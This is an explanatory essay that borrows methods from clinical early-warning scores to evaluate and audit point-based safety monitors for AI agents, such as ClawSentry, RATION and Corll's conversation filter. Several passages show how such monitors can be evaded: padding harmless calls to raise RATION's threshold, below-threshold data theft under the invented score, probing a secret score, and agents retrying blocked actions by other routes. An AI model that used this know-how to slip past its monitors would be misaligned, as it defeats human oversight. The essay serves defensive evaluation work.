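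Some medical models are updated on a schedule. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* reports yearly updates for QRISK, the British model of cardiovascular risk. *Risk-Adjusting Mortality in the Nationwide Veterans Affairs Healthcare System* describes a model that the VA uses to compare death rates between hospitals and recalibrates every year. A yearly check would be too infrequent for an AI filter. It makes more sense to check the filter at regular intervals and after every new version of the agent, every upstream update and every new product.

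A revision also needs its own test, because it can make a score worse. The second oxygen scale in NEWS2 lowered discrimination for deaths, and Pimentel and colleagues found no improvement for cardiac arrests or unplanned intensive care admissions. But Wong and colleagues found that Epic's second sepsis model did better than the first on every measure in their test.

A developer can't always choose when to retire a score. Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that the service will end on December 31, 2026, and that Google won't offer direct help with moving to another one. A filter that still uses Perspective will then lose that signal. Copying the old threshold to a different toxicity model would be a mistake, because a score of 0.5 can mean something else there. While Perspective is still running, a developer can score the same texts with both models and find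 the threshold on the new one that catches the same share of known attacks. After the shutdown, the Perspective scores that Hartmann and colleagues have published for 5.9 million pieces of text can serve as a partial substitute.

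## What happens after an alert

A score can be accurate and up to date and still do no good. Someone has to see the alert, believe it, be able to respond, and do so in time. The alert must also give staff information they didn't already have, as *Unplanned transfers from wards to intensive care units* points out.

The losses at each step after an alert compound. Suppose 100 patients deteriorate on a ward and the score flags 80 of them. If staff see 90% of the alerts, act on 60% of those they see, and arrive in time for 70% of those they act on, they reach about 30 patients. If they would have noticed half of these anyway, the score has helped 15. A score that flagged all 100 patients would raise that number to 19, but it would rise to 23 if staff kept the original score and acted on 90% of the alerts they see.

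A filter that calls in a human reviewer depends on all of these steps. One that blocks an action automatically skips most of them, though the agent may then find another way to do the same thing.

### Does using NEWS save lives?

Scott and colleagues searched for every study that compared patients' outcomes with and without NEWS or NEWS2, and found 20. Eleven had usable figures on deaths, most of which occurred in the hospital. The pooled odds ratio for death was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.94). That would mean about 11 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, but the reviewers rate the certainty of this evidence as low.

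The main reason is the design of the studies. Seventeen of the 20 compared the same place before and after it introduced the score, with no control group, so anything else that improved in the meantime counts as an effect of the score. Many also compared different times of year. A Taiwanese study outside the review, *Implementation of an Electronic National Early Warning System to Decrease Clinical Deterioration*, did the same. Adverse events fell from 6.06% to 5.51% of hospital stays after the hospital introduced an electronic NEWS, but the baseline ran from October to February, while the last period ran from September to December, leaving out the two coldest months.

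In the review, only the uncontrolled studies showed a fall in deaths. The largest study with a comparison group covered 13 million UK patients and found an odds ratio of 1.00. It compared hospitals that used NEWS with hospitals that used other warning systems, so it can't show whether having a score is better than having none. Excluding results published only as conference abstracts moved the pooled odds ratio to 0.91 (interval 0.78 to 1.07).

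Deaths fell more where hospitals introduced NEWS as part of a package, which often included a protocol for calling a rapid response team. Scott and colleagues suggest that the response to alerts may be the weak point. They cite research in which staff often didn't follow the rules for calling for help because of fear, hierarchy or a lack of confidence.

### The randomized trial

The review includes one randomized trial, *The introduction of a rapid response system in acute hospitals* (Haegdorens, Van Bogaert and colleagues, 2018). It used a stepped-wedge design, in which groups of wards switch from usual care to the new system on different dates. Nurses in Belgian hospitals had four hours of training, then began using NEWS, a standard way of reporting to doctors, and a plan for the medical response. The final analysis covered 28 wards in seven hospitals, with 34,267 admissions under usual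 care and 35,389 under the new system.

| Events per 1,000 admissions | Usual care | With NEWS | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected deaths | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.82 (0.34 to 1.95) |
| Cardiac arrests with resuscitation | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.71 (0.33 to 1.52) |
| Unplanned intensive care admissions | 6.5 | 10.3 | 1.23 (0.91 to 1.65) |

The unexpected death rate was less than half as high with NEWS, but most of the apparent benefit disappeared after Haegdorens and colleagues adjusted for the date and for differences between the groups of wards. The date matters because in a stepped-wedge trial, most of the patients under the new system are treated later than those under the old one. An uncontrolled study would probably have reported the unadjusted difference as a success.

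The trial doesn't show that NEWS has no effect, either. Its interval for unexpected deaths is compatible with anything from a two-thirds reduction to a near doubling. These deaths were rarer than the researchers had expected. A trial would need about 235,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of one-fifth from 1.5 per 1,000, even if it randomized patients individually. It is also unclear whether the extra intensive care admissions, if real, were good or bad, since some may have been patients whom staff rescued earlier.

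### An alert that nurses ignored

*Minimal Impact of Implemented Early Warning Score and Best Practice Alert* (Bedoya et al., 2019) examined the effect of automating NEWS at two American hospitals. The patient-record system calculated the total and alerted the patient's nurse when the total reached 7. The study compared 42,402 patients before the change with 42,920 after it.

The rate of death or transfer to intensive care didn't change significantly. The adjusted hazard ratio, which compares how quickly events occurred in the two periods, was 0.94 at the academic hospital (0.84 to 1.05) and 0.90 at the community hospital (0.77 to 1.05). A modest benefit is therefore possible, although this was another before-and-after study.

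The alert fired 175,357 times, or about four times for every patient in the second period. A death or transfer followed within 12 hours of 7.4% of alerts at the community hospital and 2.2% at the academic hospital. Bedoya and colleagues report that nurses generally ignored the alerts. If nurses seldom acted on them, true alarms hidden by successful treatment are unlikely to account for much of the low figure.

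Alert fatigue, the habit of ignoring alerts after too many false ones, can make a more sensitive threshold less useful. Suppose a strict threshold flags 60 of 100 deteriorating patients and nurses respond to 80% of its alerts, so they reach 48 patients. If a looser threshold flags 80 patients but the extra false alarms reduce the response rate to 50%, nurses reach only 40. A calculation that assumes a fixed response rate would wrongly favor the looser threshold.

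*Evaluation of NEWS2 response thresholds in a retrospective observational study* describes a related problem with automation. NEWS2 was originally recorded on paper, and ward staff informally decided, rightly or wrongly, which high scores to pass on. A computer passes on every high score, so the same doctors have more alerts to answer.

Bedoya and colleagues got better predictions when they refitted the weights to each hospital's own data. Better predictions would give nurses fewer reasons to ignore the alert, but the researchers didn't test whether nurses would start responding to it.

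### Kaiser's remote nurses

Kaiser Permanente, a large American health care provider, designed its Advance Alert Monitor around the response to its alerts. Escobar, Liu and colleagues (2020) describe the system in *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration*. Every hour, a logistic regression calculates each ward patient's risk of deteriorating within 12 hours, using records that include vital signs, lab tests and other illnesses. The system issues an alert when the risk reaches 8%.

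The alerts go to specially trained nurses working remotely, and ward staff don't see them. The remote nurses first read the patient's chart. If they are concerned, they call a rapid response nurse at the hospital, who examines the patient and contacts the doctor. The rapid response nurses are on duty around the clock and have no regular patients. The remote nurses then check that the hospital has followed the procedure. The doctor can start a rescue plan, arrange an urgent palliative care consultation, or do both.

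Kaiser introduced the program at 19 hospitals in stages between 2016 and 2019. Escobar and colleagues compared two groups of hospitalizations: 15,487 in which a patient reached the alert threshold at a hospital with the program running, and 28,462 in which a patient would have triggered an alert if it had been running. After adjustment, deaths within 30 days of the real or hypothetical alert were 16% lower with the program (relative risk 0.84, interval 0.78 to 0.90).

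The model itself doesn't seem unusually accurate. It has an AUROC of 0.82 and, at its threshold, a sensitivity of 49%. NEWS at 5 points did about as well at Yale New Haven, though with different patients and a somewhat different outcome. The more distinctive features are the low number of alerts, one new one a day for every 35 patients, and the staff whose job is to answer them.

This is fairly strong evidence for the program as a whole, but the study wasn't a randomized trial. Only the order of the first three hospitals was random, and the comparison group included patients from the year before the rollout began. The statistical model adjusted for trends over time, but it may not have removed their effects completely. The study also can't separate the effect of the alerts from that of the extra nurses, who might have saved lives even with a different score.

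A person who screens alerts can also help without a remote team. In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, an emergency department sent sepsis alerts to nurses, who passed about 55% of them on to doctors. Patients whose alerts were passed on were more likely to get antibiotics promptly. But nurses probably passed on the more convincing cases, so this difference doesn't measure the effect of the alert.

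### Scores that route cases

Some AI filters also use a cheap score to decide which cases deserve an expensive look. ClawSentry, the monitor for AI agents by Wang and colleagues, is the most fully described example. It rates each action on the danger of the tool (*D*₁), the sensitivity of the target (*D*₂), the danger of the command (*D*₃), recent risky behavior in the session (*D*₄), distrust of the agent (*D*₅) and signs of injected instructions (*D*₆). With its high-security settings, the score is

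$$S = \left[0.40\max(D_1,D_2,D_3) + 0.25D_4 + 0.15D_5\right]\left(1 + 0.70\,\frac{D_6}{3}\right).$$

A score of 0.50 means medium risk, 1.20 high and 1.80 critical. The score uses only the largest of the first three ratings, so that one dangerous command isn't counted three times. If that rating is 2, the next two are 1 and there is no sign of injection, the score is 0.80 + 0.25 + 0.15 = 1.20, or high. The strongest sign of injection would multiply this by 1.7 and make it critical. If the other ratings are all zero, even the strongest sign leaves the score at zero, so hidden instructions raise the score only when the action itself carries some risk.

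Fixed rules can decide a case before the score is used. Using a dangerous tool on a credential file is critical whatever the score, and reading an ordinary project file is low-risk unless something suggests an injection. When the rules and score leave an action unclear, a language model reviews it. If it is still unclear, another model investigates, with permission to read files but not to change anything.

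The reviewing model can raise the risk score freely, but it needs a separately checked clearance to lower it. This precaution is sensible because the language model in CARE let many attacks through.

In a test with 8,310 events, 1,036 went to the first reviewer and 114 went to the investigator. Some events may have gone to both, so between 12.5% and 13.8% of events got any deeper review. Every case in the test contained a tampered skill package, and the share could be different in ordinary work.

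### What ClawSentry's results measure

Wang and colleagues tested the whole system with five combinations of agent software and language model, on a benchmark of 155 tasks with tampered packages. Attacks succeeded in 33.5% to 49.7% of cases without protection and in 9.1% to 15.0% with it. The unprotected rates come from the benchmark's publication, so small differences in setup may account for part of the gap. The attackers didn't know ClawSentry's rules.

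With ClawSentry's protection, the agents' completion rate on these tasks fell by 5.0 to 14.7 percentage points. However, many of the failures seem to come from the tampering itself. In a separate comparison, an agent completed 30 of 60 tasks with a clean package, 19 with a tampered package and no protection, and 15 with a tampered package and ClawSentry. When both the task and the package were clean, protected agents completed 98.7% of the tasks they had always completed without protection.

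ClawSentry also reviews each package before an agent first uses it. In a test of two reviewing models, the first wrongly blocked 4 of 53 clean packages (7.5%) and caught all 48 malicious ones. The second wrongly blocked 3 clean packages (5.7%) and caught 43 malicious ones. Because the test had so few clean packages, the 95% confidence interval for the 7.5% rate is wide, at about 3% to 18%.

These results measure ClawSentry as a whole. They don't validate the score's weights of 0.40, 0.25 and 0.15, just as Kaiser's results don't validate its regression. The package review doesn't use the score's formula, and when Wang and colleagues switched that review off, the attack success rate rose from 12.7% to 23.7%. When they switched off the memory of blocked actions, which catches agents that retry in another form, it rose to 19.3%. They didn't report a version without the score, so its weights could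 be excellent or nearly irrelevant.

### Warning or blocking

The response to an alert can matter a great deal even when detection stays the same. Wang and colleagues tested one agent on 60 tasks to compare three ways of responding to a suspicious package.

| Response | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Block the package | 8.5% | 18.6% |
| Add a warning to the package's documentation | 24.6% | 21.1% |
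| Send the agent a safety note while it works | 10.5% | 17.5% |

The warning let through nearly three times as many attacks as blocking did. An agent that has read the package may already be following its instructions, and a general caution gives it little reason to stop. Blocking and the safety note differed by about one attack, so the test doesn't show which is better.

ClawSentry can also refer an unclear action to a person. Nobody was available during the tests, so the system treated every referral as a block. The tests therefore did not measure whether a busy developer would read the request carefully or approve it out of habit.

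At the lowest risk level, PRISM, Li's system of graded responses, only warns the agent, which can still use all its tools. That seems reasonable if most weak signals are false alarms, but because warnings are weak, they may not protect much when the signals are real.

Letting risk build up across messages is a plausible idea, but Li's published tests are too early to settle whether it helps. They use 110 hand-written cases. On the 30 that tested text scanning, the rules that supply the suspicious signals got 15 right. The scanner got 26 right with help from a simulated language model, but the test files supplied that model's verdicts. No one has yet compared PRISM with a version that judges each message separately, though Li plans to.

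### Raising the threshold after each interruption

A filter can also limit repeated alerts by becoming less sensitive after each one. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent monitor that does this. It keeps separate counts of an agent's tool calls, its calls that change data or contact other parties, and the tokens (pieces of text) it uses. Each count's threshold starts at the 95th percentile in past harmless runs of similar tasks. When an agent would exceed a threshold, the monitor holds the call, asks the agent to reconsider, and multiplies that threshold by 1.5.

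If the threshold starts at 10 tool calls and the agent continues after each interruption, the monitor interrupts at calls 11, 16, 23, 34, 51 and 76. The table compares this with a monitor that interrupts at every call after the tenth.

| Tool calls in the task (invented example) | Interruptions with a fixed threshold | Interruptions with RATION's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 1 |
| 20 | 10 | 2 |
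| 50 | 40 | 4 |
| 100 | 90 | 6 |

The rule reduces interruptions but misses more cases. If hidden instructions take over the agent from call 60 to call 70, this count triggers no interruption, because the threshold has already risen to about 76. The fixed threshold would have triggered an interruption at all 11 calls. An attacker could also tell the agent to make harmless calls first, so that the threshold rises before the harmful ones begin.

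The damage is limited because RATION's other rules don't loosen. If the user names one email recipient, the monitor blocks a message to anyone else, however many interruptions there have been. It also blocks any tool that isn't on the list for that type of task. On the AgentDyn benchmark, these stricter rules reduced successful attacks from 53.7% to 5.9%, and adding the counts reduced them further to 1.4%. But the counts also lowered the share of tasks completed under attack from 63.6% to 57.3%. On a set of telecom tasks, adding the counts left the rate of successful attacks unchanged at 6.4%.

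Du and colleagues varied the starting threshold and found little effect. On AgentDyn, attacks succeeded 1.1% of the time with the threshold set at the 80th percentile, 1.4% at the 95th and 1.0% at the maximum. These tests didn't vary the factor of 1.5, so they don't show whether a smaller factor would catch more attacks or only interrupt more work.

Agents may not get alert fatigue, since a language model doesn't tire as a nurse does, but each interruption uses tokens and can derail a task. Du and colleagues also suggest that a developer could ask the user to confirm such cases, and users can get alert fatigue. Capan, Hoover and colleagues studied the same trade-off in hospitals. They used old patient records to compare three sets of rules for triggering and muting alerts, weighing the chance of early recognition against the number of alerts. An AI developer could replay old sessions in the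 same way before choosing a factor.

### How to test whether a filter helps

Replaying old sessions can't show how people or agents would have responded to alerts. A team has to run the filter on live work to learn that, and it makes sense to start with a silent trial, in which the filter scores every session but doesn't warn or block. Reviewers label a random sample of sessions afterward. The trial shows how many alerts to expect, and because the filter doesn't intervene, it can't make a correct alert look false by preventing the harm it predicted. The team will still want to block the few actions that could do irreversible damage.

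The team can then switch the filter on for one group at a time, in random order.

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Silent | Live | Live | Live |
| Group B | Silent | Silent | Live | Live |
| Group C | Silent | Silent | Silent | Live |

If the agent gets a new model in month 3, all three groups get it together, and group C still shows what happens without live alerts. A before-and-after comparison could not separate the new model's effect from the filter's. Critical Care Reviews describes a hospital trial, SCREEN, that combined silent running with a staggered rollout. Wards in five hospitals switched from masked to live sepsis alerts in nine steps. The alerts used qSOFA, a point score based on three signs. A trial of a filter needs many more groups than the three in the table, because chance differences between a few teams could easily hide the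 filter's effect.

A team can use less data to test a narrower question, whether review helps sessions near the threshold, by randomizing which of them get reviewed. In the invented agent score, a total of 3 means a risk of about 3%, and the filter calls a reviewer only at 4. The team could send a random half of the sessions with a total of 3 to a reviewer and let the rest continue. If review cut the share that ended in harm from 3% to 0.6%, about 480 sessions in each half would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Since 400 in every 10,000 sessions have a total of 3, the team would need about 24,000 sessions in all. The hospital trial would need far more, because the sessions near the threshold are riskier than average and the assumed effect is large.

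The team should measure harm at any point in the session as the outcome, since an agent that is blocked from one route may find another. People who don't know which sessions had a review should judge whether harm occurred. The team should also count completed tasks and reviewers' hours, or a filter that stops nearly everything will look like a success.

Unlike hospital trials, filter trials have to account for attackers. If the filter draws a random threshold for each session, an attacker can keep starting new sessions until they get the lenient threshold. Assigning each account one threshold for the whole trial makes this harder, though an attacker with many accounts could still search for a lenient one.

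## Auditing a point score

Anyone with a score's list of points can find some of its faults in an afternoon, whereas a randomized trial takes months. They can add up the points to see which combinations of signals raise an alert and which never will, but they need data to tell whether those are the right combinations.

Developers can easily make the mistake of offering transparency as a reason to trust the weights. Quadri (2026) is more careful in presenting *KYA*, open-source software that scores AI agents with hand-set points, such as 30 for an agent with no human oversight and 8 for each tool that needs an administrator's permission. Quadri says that anyone can inspect and adjust these points, but doesn't claim that they are optimal and leaves calibration on real data to future work.

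### Reading the agent score

The invented agent score gives 3 points for a credential file, 2 for sending data to an unlisted address, 2 for deleting files outside the working folder, 1 for outside text that contains instructions for an AI, and 1 for a retry after a refusal. The threshold is 4.

The first step is to list every minimal set of signals that reaches the threshold, meaning a set that would fall short if any one signal were removed. There are seven such sets, and each of the other 14 combinations that raise an alert contains at least one of them. It helps to think of an honest session that fits each minimal set.

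| Smallest set that raises an alert | Total | An honest session that fits (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Credential file, unlisted address | 5 | The agent logs in to a new web host and uploads a site |
| Credential file, deletion | 5 | The agent replaces an expired key and clears old backups |
| Credential file, outside text | 4 | The agent follows a software library's setup guide for AI agents |
| Credential file, retry | 4 | The engineer's website repair |
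| Unlisted address, deletion | 4 | The agent moves a shared folder to new storage |
| Unlisted address, outside text, retry | 4 | The agent follows a supplier's upload guide, and the first upload fails |
| Deletion, outside text, retry | 4 | The agent follows a cleanup guide and needs a second attempt |

The next step is to list the largest sets of signals that stay below the threshold. There are six: a credential file alone, outside text with a retry, and either of the 2-point signals with either of the 1-point signals. One of these is the successful theft described earlier, in which an agent obeyed a web page and sent out a customer file. Another is the case of an agent that is refused, tries again and deletes files outside its folder. A designer who sees such a case listed may well want to change the points. Each signal also counts only once, so an agent that sends out 500 customer files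 gets the same 2 points as one that sends a single file.

No signal triggers an alert alone. To find signals that never matter, the auditor takes each signal in turn, goes through the 16 combinations of the other four, and counts how often adding it changes the decision. The credential file changes the decision in 9 of the 16 combinations, each 2-point signal in 5, and each 1-point signal in 3, so all five matter. But a signal can have points and no effect. In a score with two 3-point signals, one 1-point signal and a threshold of 6, the 1-point signal would never change a decision.

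The last step is to list which events, alone or combined, score the same. Here, sending data to an unlisted address scores the same as deleting files, or as outside text plus a retry. If the points express likelihood, data can test whether these are equivalent. On the refitted curve, any session with a total of 2 has a 1.5% risk, so sessions with only an unlisted address should involve misbehavior about as often as sessions with only outside text and a retry. If the points express severity, the designers have to decide whether they consider the two equally bad.

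An auditor should also recalculate the scores in any published examples. In Quadri's example of a loan-review agent, the base score and listed points add up to 73, and a multiplier of 1.25 raises that to 91, which is "critical". Quadri reports 77, which is "high". Credits omitted from the example could explain the difference, but a reader can't tell. Another agent scores 84 and is labeled "critical", although the "high" band runs from 60 to 84.

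### Corll's score on paper

Corll's conversation score is harder to read because it also depends on the number of messages. It is the worst message's score, plus 0.45 times the share of suspicious messages, plus 0.15 for each extra category. The categories are orders to switch modes (0.5), instructions planted for later (0.4), claims of approval (0.3) and probing questions (0.3). The table leaves out the formula's two bonuses and assumes that phrases in separate messages appear once each.

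| Phrases in the conversation | When the filter blocks |
|---|---|
| Any two categories in one message | Always |
| Any three categories | Always |
| Mode switch and one other category, in separate messages | If there are at most 18 messages |
| Planted instruction and either 0.3 category, in separate messages | If there are at most 6 messages |
| Both 0.3 categories, in separate messages | If there are at most 3 messages |
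| Mode switch only | If at least 4 in 9 messages contain it |
| Planted instruction only | If at least 2 in 3 messages contain it |
| One 0.3 category only | If at least 8 in 9 messages contain it |

The totals at 18 and 6 messages are exactly 0.7, so a computer's rounding could tip them either way.

The top row is a little surprising because the formula is meant to tolerate isolated suspicious phrasing. A message that matches even the two weakest categories gets 0.6 from them, plus 0.15 for the second category, so a single message can block a conversation of any length. The filter allowed all 60 test conversations with one suspicious message, but none of those messages can have matched two categories.

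The bonus for rising scores has a similar effect. It adds 0.2 when scores rise over the last three messages, and Corll says it isn't enough to cause a block on its own. But three scores can't rise in a row unless the last is at least 0.4 and two categories have appeared. The total is then at least 0.4 + 0.15 + 0.2 = 0.75, so every conversation that gets the bonus also gets blocked.

Suppose a web developer's fortieth message is "remember this for later" (0.4), the previous one, about the cache, began "can you try to bypass" (0.3), and the rest were routine. The total is 0.77, and the filter blocks the conversation. If the last two messages were swapped, the total would be 0.57.

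### The repetition bonus

The other bonus, for nearly identical messages, is 0.7, which equals the threshold and is therefore enough to cause a block by itself. Corll describes the bonus as "near-threshold alone", which doesn't match the published numbers. This may be loose wording, since Corll also argues that repeated attempts are strong evidence of an attack. The software may also differ from the paper. Someone with the software could check by sending it four nearly identical harmless messages.

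The condition requires four messages in a row, each at least 20 tokens long and each similar to the one before it. Two messages count as similar if they share more than half of their three-word sequences. A writer could easily meet the condition by accident by sending four drafts of a 100-word paragraph, with ten scattered words changed each time. Corll attributes the 121 false alarms in the test to suspicious phrases, not repetition, so this may be rare in ordinary chats. It could be more common in a product for editing text.

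### One collection or two

Corll reports testing the score on a separate 20% of the data, but the final results and the chart of the tuning results both cover the whole collection of 588 attacks and 10,066 harmless conversations. A fifth of it would be about 118 attacks and 2,013 harmless conversations. The results and the chart also give the same sensitivity, false-positive rate and F1 at the chosen setting.

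It is therefore unclear whether the tuning and test cases were separate. Corll may have redrawn the chart later with the test data, or run both analyses on the whole collection. A list of the cases in each part would show whether they overlapped.

The effect on the reported sensitivity is probably small, because sensitivity changes little between persistence factors of 0.40 and 0.50. The uncertainty is larger if the true test set was a fifth of the collection. The 95% confidence interval for a sensitivity of about 91% is 88% to 93% with all 588 attacks, but 84% to 95% with 118.

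Corll later looked directly for this kind of problem in work on a different detector. *The Mirror Design Pattern* (Corll, 2026) reports an overlap between training and test data of 18.6% in one early collection and 7% in another. Corll fixed this by setting the test cases aside first, then comparing digital fingerprints of the texts before every run to confirm that no text was in both sets. An auditor can ask any developer for the result of such a check.

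### What only data can show

A data audit needs cases with known outcomes, including cases that the score didn't flag. In the earlier example, reviewers read 10,000 sessions rated by the invented agent score and found 82 cases of misbehavior, 25 of them among the 200 alerts. The auditor can remove one signal at a time, keep the threshold at 4, and recount the alerts and the cases of misbehavior among them.

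| Signal removed (invented example) | Alerts | Misbehavior caught | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 25 | 12.5% |
| Credential file | 20 | 6 | 30.0% |
| Unlisted address | 166 | 16 | 9.6% |
| Deletion | 176 | 20 | 11.4% |
| Outside text | 165 | 19 | 11.5% |
| Retry | 110 | 24 | 21.8% |

Outside text and a retry have the same points and, on paper, change the same number of decisions. In the data, the point for outside text catches six cases and adds 29 false alarms, while the point for a retry catches one case and adds 89. If the team accepts up to 19 false alarms per catch, it should keep the point for outside text and probably drop the one for a retry. The case for dropping the retry point is uncertain because one case in 90 alerts has a 95% confidence interval of 0.2% to 6%, which just includes the threshold risk of 5%.

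The next test is to vary the weights. The designer and a colleague disagreed earlier about whether a credential file should be worth 3 points or 2. The choice affects only two of the 32 combinations, but those two produce 105 of the 200 alerts in these data. None of the 80 alerts for a credential file and a retry involved misbehavior, while five of the 25 for a credential file and outside text did. Dropping the point for retries would therefore be better than lowering the points for credential files.

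Without outcome data, varying the weights shows only how much the results depend on them. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) scores AI agents with two formulas that use different weights. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.73, but only 46% of the agents got the same label from both formulas, out of five possible labels. The paper sensibly recommends using its score to decide what to review first, not to certify agents. Quadri found that adding multipliers for dangerous combinations changed the labels of two out of six agents, but that test couldn't show whether the new labels were better.

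If outcome data are available, the auditor should check ranking, calibration and the threshold together. *STARS* (2026) combines a fixed risk score for an agent's skill with a score for the particular request. Giving most of the weight to the request score often increased the number of high-risk cases found for the same amount of review, but it could also worsen calibration and make fixed thresholds less reliable.

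The auditor also needs to check calibration in each group that the score might treat differently, such as users of different languages. For a filter that matches phrases, the auditor can translate a set of labeled attacks and harmless requests and score them again. The content stays the same, so a drop in sensitivity must come from the language or the translation. Each group needs enough cases for a reliable estimate. Corll's later detector covers 31 combinations of attack type and language, but its test set has 524 cases, or about 17 per combination if they are evenly spread. If eight of those 17 were attacks and the detector caught them all, its true sensitivity for that combination could still be below 70%.

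A score should also do better than a rule that needs no points. In the agent example, the rule "a credential file plus anything else" raises 180 alerts and catches 19 cases. The full score raises 20 more alerts and catches six more cases, so it is worth using, though the simple rule accounts for most of the cases caught.

It is also useful to compare the point score with a fitted model. The 82 cases give about 16 per signal, roughly what Dawes thought fitted weights need before they do better than equal ones. The auditor has to test both scores on new sessions, or the fitted model will have an unfair advantage.

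Corll's later detector is a fitted model with up to thousands of weights on short character sequences. It caught 96% of the attacks in its test, though this figure isn't comparable with the conversation score's because the detector judges single messages. It takes under a millisecond, so speed alone is no longer a good reason to set points by hand. Reading the weights also showed that models trained on poorly matched examples had learned to react to words like "password", which indicate a sensitive topic but not an attack. But nobody could list every smallest set of signals for a model of that size.

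Finally, the auditor needs a random sample of unflagged cases to estimate what the score misses. The list of the largest silent sets shows where to look more closely, such as sessions with outside text and an unlisted address. In the agent example, 21 of the 57 missed cases had no signals, so no change to the points could catch them.

### PROBAST and TRIPOD

Medical researchers have standard tools for this kind of audit. PROBAST, which Gerry and colleagues used in their review of early warning scores, is a set of questions for judging whether a study of a prediction model is trustworthy. TRIPOD is a checklist of what such a study should report. A study that tested a score on the patients used to build it could follow TRIPOD fully by reporting this, but PROBAST would still count it against the study.

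*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) updates the original tool to cover machine learning as well as regression. It has 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it, in four domains. The two parts lead to separate judgments because how well a model was built doesn't determine how well it was tested. The evaluation questions are more useful for a hand-weighted score with little or no development data. The table applies one question from each domain to Corll's test, using the tool's answer options.

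| Domain | Question, adapted to an AI filter | Answer for Corll's test |
|---|---|---|
| Participants and data sources | Do the test cases represent real traffic? | Probably no: a program assembled nearly all the attacks |
| Predictors | Are all the signals available when the filter has to act? | Yes |
| Outcomes | Did people label the cases without using the signals? | No: Corll built the attacks from phrases in the score's categories |
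| Analysis | Is there evidence that no test data leaked into development? | No information: the case counts don't settle it |

Another question, especially relevant to AI filters, is whether developers who rebalanced their data to include more attacks tested the score on data they hadn't rebalanced. But none of the 34 questions covers people who try to evade the score, because patients don't try to. An auditor of a filter should also ask who tried to evade it and how much they knew about it.

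The overall PROBAST+AI rating is less useful than the individual answers because so few studies pass. *Artificial intelligence for the diagnosis and prognosis of leprosy, leishmaniasis, and schistosomiasis*, a recent review that used the tool, rated 89.9% of its studies at high risk of bias in the evaluation.

Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, give the current reporting checklist, which has 27 items. Several apply to a point score almost unchanged:

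- the full formula, and any restrictions on who can use it
- how the developers chose the thresholds
- the number of cases and true events in each analysis, including tuning
- accuracy with confidence intervals, including for important subgroups
- what to do when an input is missing or unreliable

The third item would have cleared up the question about Corll's data. Collins and colleagues didn't design the checklist for generative models such as chatbots, but a point score that monitors a chatbot is still an ordinary prediction model. If a language model supplies some of the signals, the developers should also publish its prompt, because a new prompt can change the signals. Language models have a separate checklist, TRIPOD-LLM. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* applied it to studies of kidney medicine and found that they often left out prompt details.

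A checklist doesn't guarantee good reports. *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality* examined 53 studies and found that they followed an average of 34% of the applicable recommendations in the TRIPOD reporting checklist. A buyer of AI filters would do better to require any missing items before purchase.

### Who should see the points

There is a strong case for publishing medical scores in full. Gerry and colleagues found the complete formula for only nine of 23 early warning models, and they note that independent researchers can't test or use a model without it. Publication also carries little risk, because patients gain nothing by hiding a fast pulse.

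The developer of an AI filter has to consider that attackers could use the lists from a reading audit as instructions. In the agent score, the largest silent sets show that a hidden instruction to send out one file will stay below the threshold if the agent doesn't have to retry. But an outside researcher could find the same gap and report it. The two bonuses can be checked only because Corll published the formula, the phrases and the software.

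Secrecy also gives a small score limited protection. An attacker who can run the agent and guess the score's five signals needs at most 32 trials to learn which combinations cause a pause. A list of several hundred phrases is much harder to discover this way.

Disclosure helps attackers more with some signals than with others. A thief who wants the passwords in a credential file has to open it, however many points that adds, but someone who knows that "developer mode" adds 0.5 can choose other words. It therefore seems reasonable to publish the kinds of signal, their points, the threshold and the test results, but to show exact phrases and address lists only to auditors who agree to keep them confidential. TRIPOD+AI allows this, since developers should report restrictions on access but need not remove them all.

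People whose work the filter stops need to know which specific actions raised the score. The engineer whose website repair set off an alert can contest it only if the notice lists the credential file and the retry. This reveals part of the score, but only to someone who already knows what the agent did.

Outside testers don't always need to know a score's points to audit it. The Michigan team found the faults in Epic's sepsis model by comparing its scores with patients' records. A developer who keeps a filter's points secret could still let independent testers run the filter on their own cases, though attackers with the same access would learn a lot.

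### A one-page record

A short record can keep the results of both audits together with the score. The one below is for the invented agent score.

| Field | Entry (invented example) |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Pause an agent's session and call a reviewer; not for suspending users |
| Outcome | An attempted harmful or unauthorized action in one session, judged by someone who hasn't seen the score |
| Version | 1.0, with points of 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1 and a threshold of 4; names the agent model in use during testing |
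| Tests | 10,000 sessions with 82 cases; sensitivity 30% (95% interval 22% to 41%); positive predictive value 12.5%; no tests at another company or against attackers who know the score |
| Known gaps | An agent that obeys a web page and sends out a file scores 3; 21 of the 82 cases had no signals |
| Owner | A named engineer, who proposes changes, and the head of security, who approves them |
| Retirement rule | Withdraw the score if a review of 10,000 new sessions finds a sensitivity below 20%, or if a simpler rule does as well; otherwise it expires after 12 months unless the owner renews it |

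Two people must approve changes because the team that runs an agent has an interest in a low score. *Recursive Governance* (2026) has a similar rule for a hand-set rating of how much harm an agent could do. The head of the business line assigns the rating, and the chief risk officer or a delegate countersigns it.

The owner should write the rule for retiring the score before the score goes into use, because after a bad result it is easy to find reasons why a sensitivity of 18% is good enough. The rule should also include a replacement, even if that is only "a credential file plus anything else", so that withdrawing the score doesn't leave the agents unmonitored.
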